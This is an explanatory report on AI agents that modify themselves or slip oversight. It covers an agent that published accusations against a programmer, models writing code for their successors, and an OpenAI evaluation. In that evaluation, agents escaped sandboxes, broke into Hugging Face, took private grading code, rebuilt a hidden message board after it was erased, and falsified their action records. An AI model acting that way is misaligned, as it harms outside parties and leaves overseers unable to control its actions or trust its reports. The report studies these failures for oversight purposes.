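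Shambaugh's published comparison with OpenClaw's default file shows which lines differ, but it is much harder to work out who changed them. The lines "Your a scientific programming God!" and "Always support the USA 1st ammendment" contain mistakes that suggest a person typed them, while many other lines look more like a model's writing. The operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added or changed, yet the free speech entry contains the misspelling "ammendment".

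Punctuation is weak evidence that a person may have pasted the "Don't stand down" entry into the published SOUL.md. The entry has curly apostrophes, while the rest of the file has straight ones. Shambaugh noticed the same difference between the operator's statement, which had curly apostrophes, and the agent's posts, which had straight ones, and inferred that the operator had used a word processor. However, models can produce curly apostrophes too, and the operator switched between models from several companies.

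Shambaugh gives these odds:

- 75 per cent that the agent wrote and published the attack by itself
- 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved it
- 5 per cent that a person wrote it while pretending to be an agent, or prompted a chatbot for it

He does not divide the 75 per cent between a file the operator wrote to be combative and one that became combative through the agent's own edits. He thinks a mixture is most likely, with the operator writing some lines and the agent adding or changing others. These estimates come from one person, who is well informed but was also the target of the attack.

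#### Why nobody can settle the question

The only activity logs Shambaugh had were of the agent's public actions on the code-sharing site GitHub. The operator has since deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot. No single model company has the full record either, because the operator kept switching between companies. The agent published a copy of its SOUL.md that matched the operator's copy except for the last several lines, but an operator trying to mislead people could have supplied both.

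The file did contain a safeguard, an instruction that the agent inform the user whenever it changed the file. The operator didn't report any such message about the disputed lines. The agent may have failed to send one, the operator may have missed or forgotten it, or the operator may have written the lines. A better safeguard would have been software that saved a dated copy of the file after every edit, along with a record of whether the agent or the operator had made the edit, in a place the agent couldn't alter.

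Such a record would have shown who wrote each line, but not whether the line caused the attack. To find that out, someone would have to give the same model the rejected proposal many times, with and without "Don't stand down" in its instructions. The result would still be uncertain unless they also knew which model was running that day and what else was in the agent's memory.

It is easier to judge whether the operator controlled the agent, because most of the evidence doesn't depend on who wrote the file. The operator had given the agent its own accounts and a virtual machine without access to personal data, which limited one kind of harm, but nothing prevented it from publishing accusations about a stranger. The operator learned of the problem from the agent's reports of negative feedback and responded by telling it "you should act more professional". If the agent did rewrite its instructions,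 the operator also did not notice the change when it happened.

This is one of very few cases in which self-modification may have contributed to harm to someone outside an experiment. It became known because the target was a programmer with a blog who was willing to investigate. Nobody knows how many OpenClaw agents have rewritten their files without causing harm, or how many have caused harm that no one traced to a rewrite, so the case cannot be used to estimate how often self-modification leads to harm.

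People can also exaggerate how much agents do on their own. Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54 per cent of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. MJ Rathbun spent some time there, so even if its file did drift, people may have written some of the posts that influenced it.

### Models that help to build later models

AI companies now use their models to develop new ones. In an amended filing for its planned share offering, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September 2026. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026) reported that in the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic also estimates that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude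 now leads a quarter of work* (2026). This August figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the figure for February was below 1 per cent, according to the company's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development.

The amount of code is a poor measure of progress. In August 2026, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The 26 per cent figure is a better measure, but it depends on what counts as leading a piece of work, and the ratings came from models assessing Claude's work.

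Claude's contribution is self-modification only in a loose sense. When a Claude model writes code for training its successor, its own weights, instructions and memory stay the same. Engineers still supervise the work, and people at Anthropic decide what to train and what to release. The model is one part of a larger system of people, programs and computers that produces the next model. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports Anthropic's view that no AI system has yet designed its own successor fully autonomously, but that this could happen sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

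People can keep the final decision and still lose much of their ability to make it well. Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines of code a day in 2024 and contributes 4,500 now. Reading every line would take a full eight-hour day at about six seconds per line. Other models can do much of the checking, but they may miss the same errors as the first model, a problem that Gong and colleagues describe for evaluators in general.

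Models are also making more of the choices that direct research. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A researcher who usually accepts such suggestions might have little reason to examine one, even with the authority to refuse it.

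A case at OpenAI seems closer to self-modification. The newsletter LifeArchitect.ai reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol "autonomously post-trained" GPT-5.6 Luna. Post-training is the later stage of training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour. Sol changed another model's weights, not its own, but if Luna then trained a third model, and so on, the chain of changes would be much like those in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Whether designers controlled the chain would depend on who set the training goals, ran the safety tests and could reject the result, none of which is clear from the word "autonomously".

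Outsiders can check such claims to some extent. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, was given access to unpublished material when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 case that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the company's report did not adequately support that claim. This doesn't show that the risk was high, but it is a good reason not to treat a company's published figures as enough to show that its people remain in control.

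### Agents that interfered with their own tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities with some safeguards switched off. It ran the agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got around both restrictions, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and, on 19 July, gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's further account of that day, in which five agents built on other agents' work, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

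The agents were trying to pass a test, not to rewrite themselves. But designers use such tests to help decide whether to keep, change or release a model, so the agents had reached part of the outer loop. The experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents relied on keeping the evaluator out of the agents' reach, and in July OpenAI's agents got past that kind of boundary in a working company's systems.

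#### What training had rewarded

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces part of the problem to the training of an unreleased research model that drove most of the activity. During one training run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and probed the limits of their tools. In the notation of the update rule, the agents' trajectories (τ) included cheating, the feedback (r) rewarded some of it, and the training procedure (f) reinforced it by changing the weights. OpenAI had chosen f, so the agents were not deliberately rewriting themselves. The shop's agent similarly learned from a five-star rating to give unnecessary refunds.

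The agents also communicated through an improvised message board in a system OpenAI used to distribute software. OpenAI took that system offline on 5 July, and rebuilding it erased the board. By 8 July, agents had found another way to leave messages and set up a new board. The research model had been trained while the earlier board existed, so it may well have learned to look for such channels. If so, erasing the board was a partial rollback that left the model's weights unchanged, much as Tallam's agent kept its new style after Tallam restored only its self-description.

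OpenAI's records show that the company had several warnings before the break-in. The first message appeared on 12 May, and an internal team noticed message-board activity in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were using the board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. By the company's own account, the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know that the message board existed or how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI began to recognise the scale of the problem only after another alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in.

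OpenAI eventually corrected much of this by shutting down the evaluations, removing accounts the agents had created and, on 25 July, stopping all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. Including the derived models mattered because a problem in the weights can pass to any model trained from them. These steps could not undo the agents' access to Hugging Face's private data.

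#### What the outside investigators could see

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the main message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many had tasks that could not be completed as intended, and they were looking for a way to make a false success look genuine.

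Many agents already had the answer that the scoring program required, but they broke into another company's systems because they mistakenly believed the program would also check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores, so a designer who watched only the scores would have seen no sign of it.

The investigators had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Some of the agents had looked for ways to alter these records, and METR found falsified actions in roughly 7 per cent of the records it evaluated. The falsification it found was small in scale and doesn't seem to have hidden the main events. The 7 per cent figure excludes any falsification that METR didn't detect.

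METR's access was unusually good for an outside organisation, but it had limits:

- The events in training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems were outside the investigation's scope.
- The records did not include all the agents' communications.
- There was too much material to read, so the researchers relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR states that, apart from removals it points out, nothing important to its conclusions is missing.

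METR also did not check OpenAI's technical report. METR's findings therefore support OpenAI's account of how agents cooperated against Hugging Face, but not its account of what happened on 19 July or of how training contributed, which still relies on OpenAI's own statements.

The incident is strong evidence that capable agents can sometimes get past limits their designers thought were secure. It is much weaker evidence about how often this happens, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards and many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe, but the incident did not test that claim.

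According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to go further and establish which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. An agent that edits itself every night could go through dozens of versions in that time, so investigators would also need a saved copy of the version that caused the harm.
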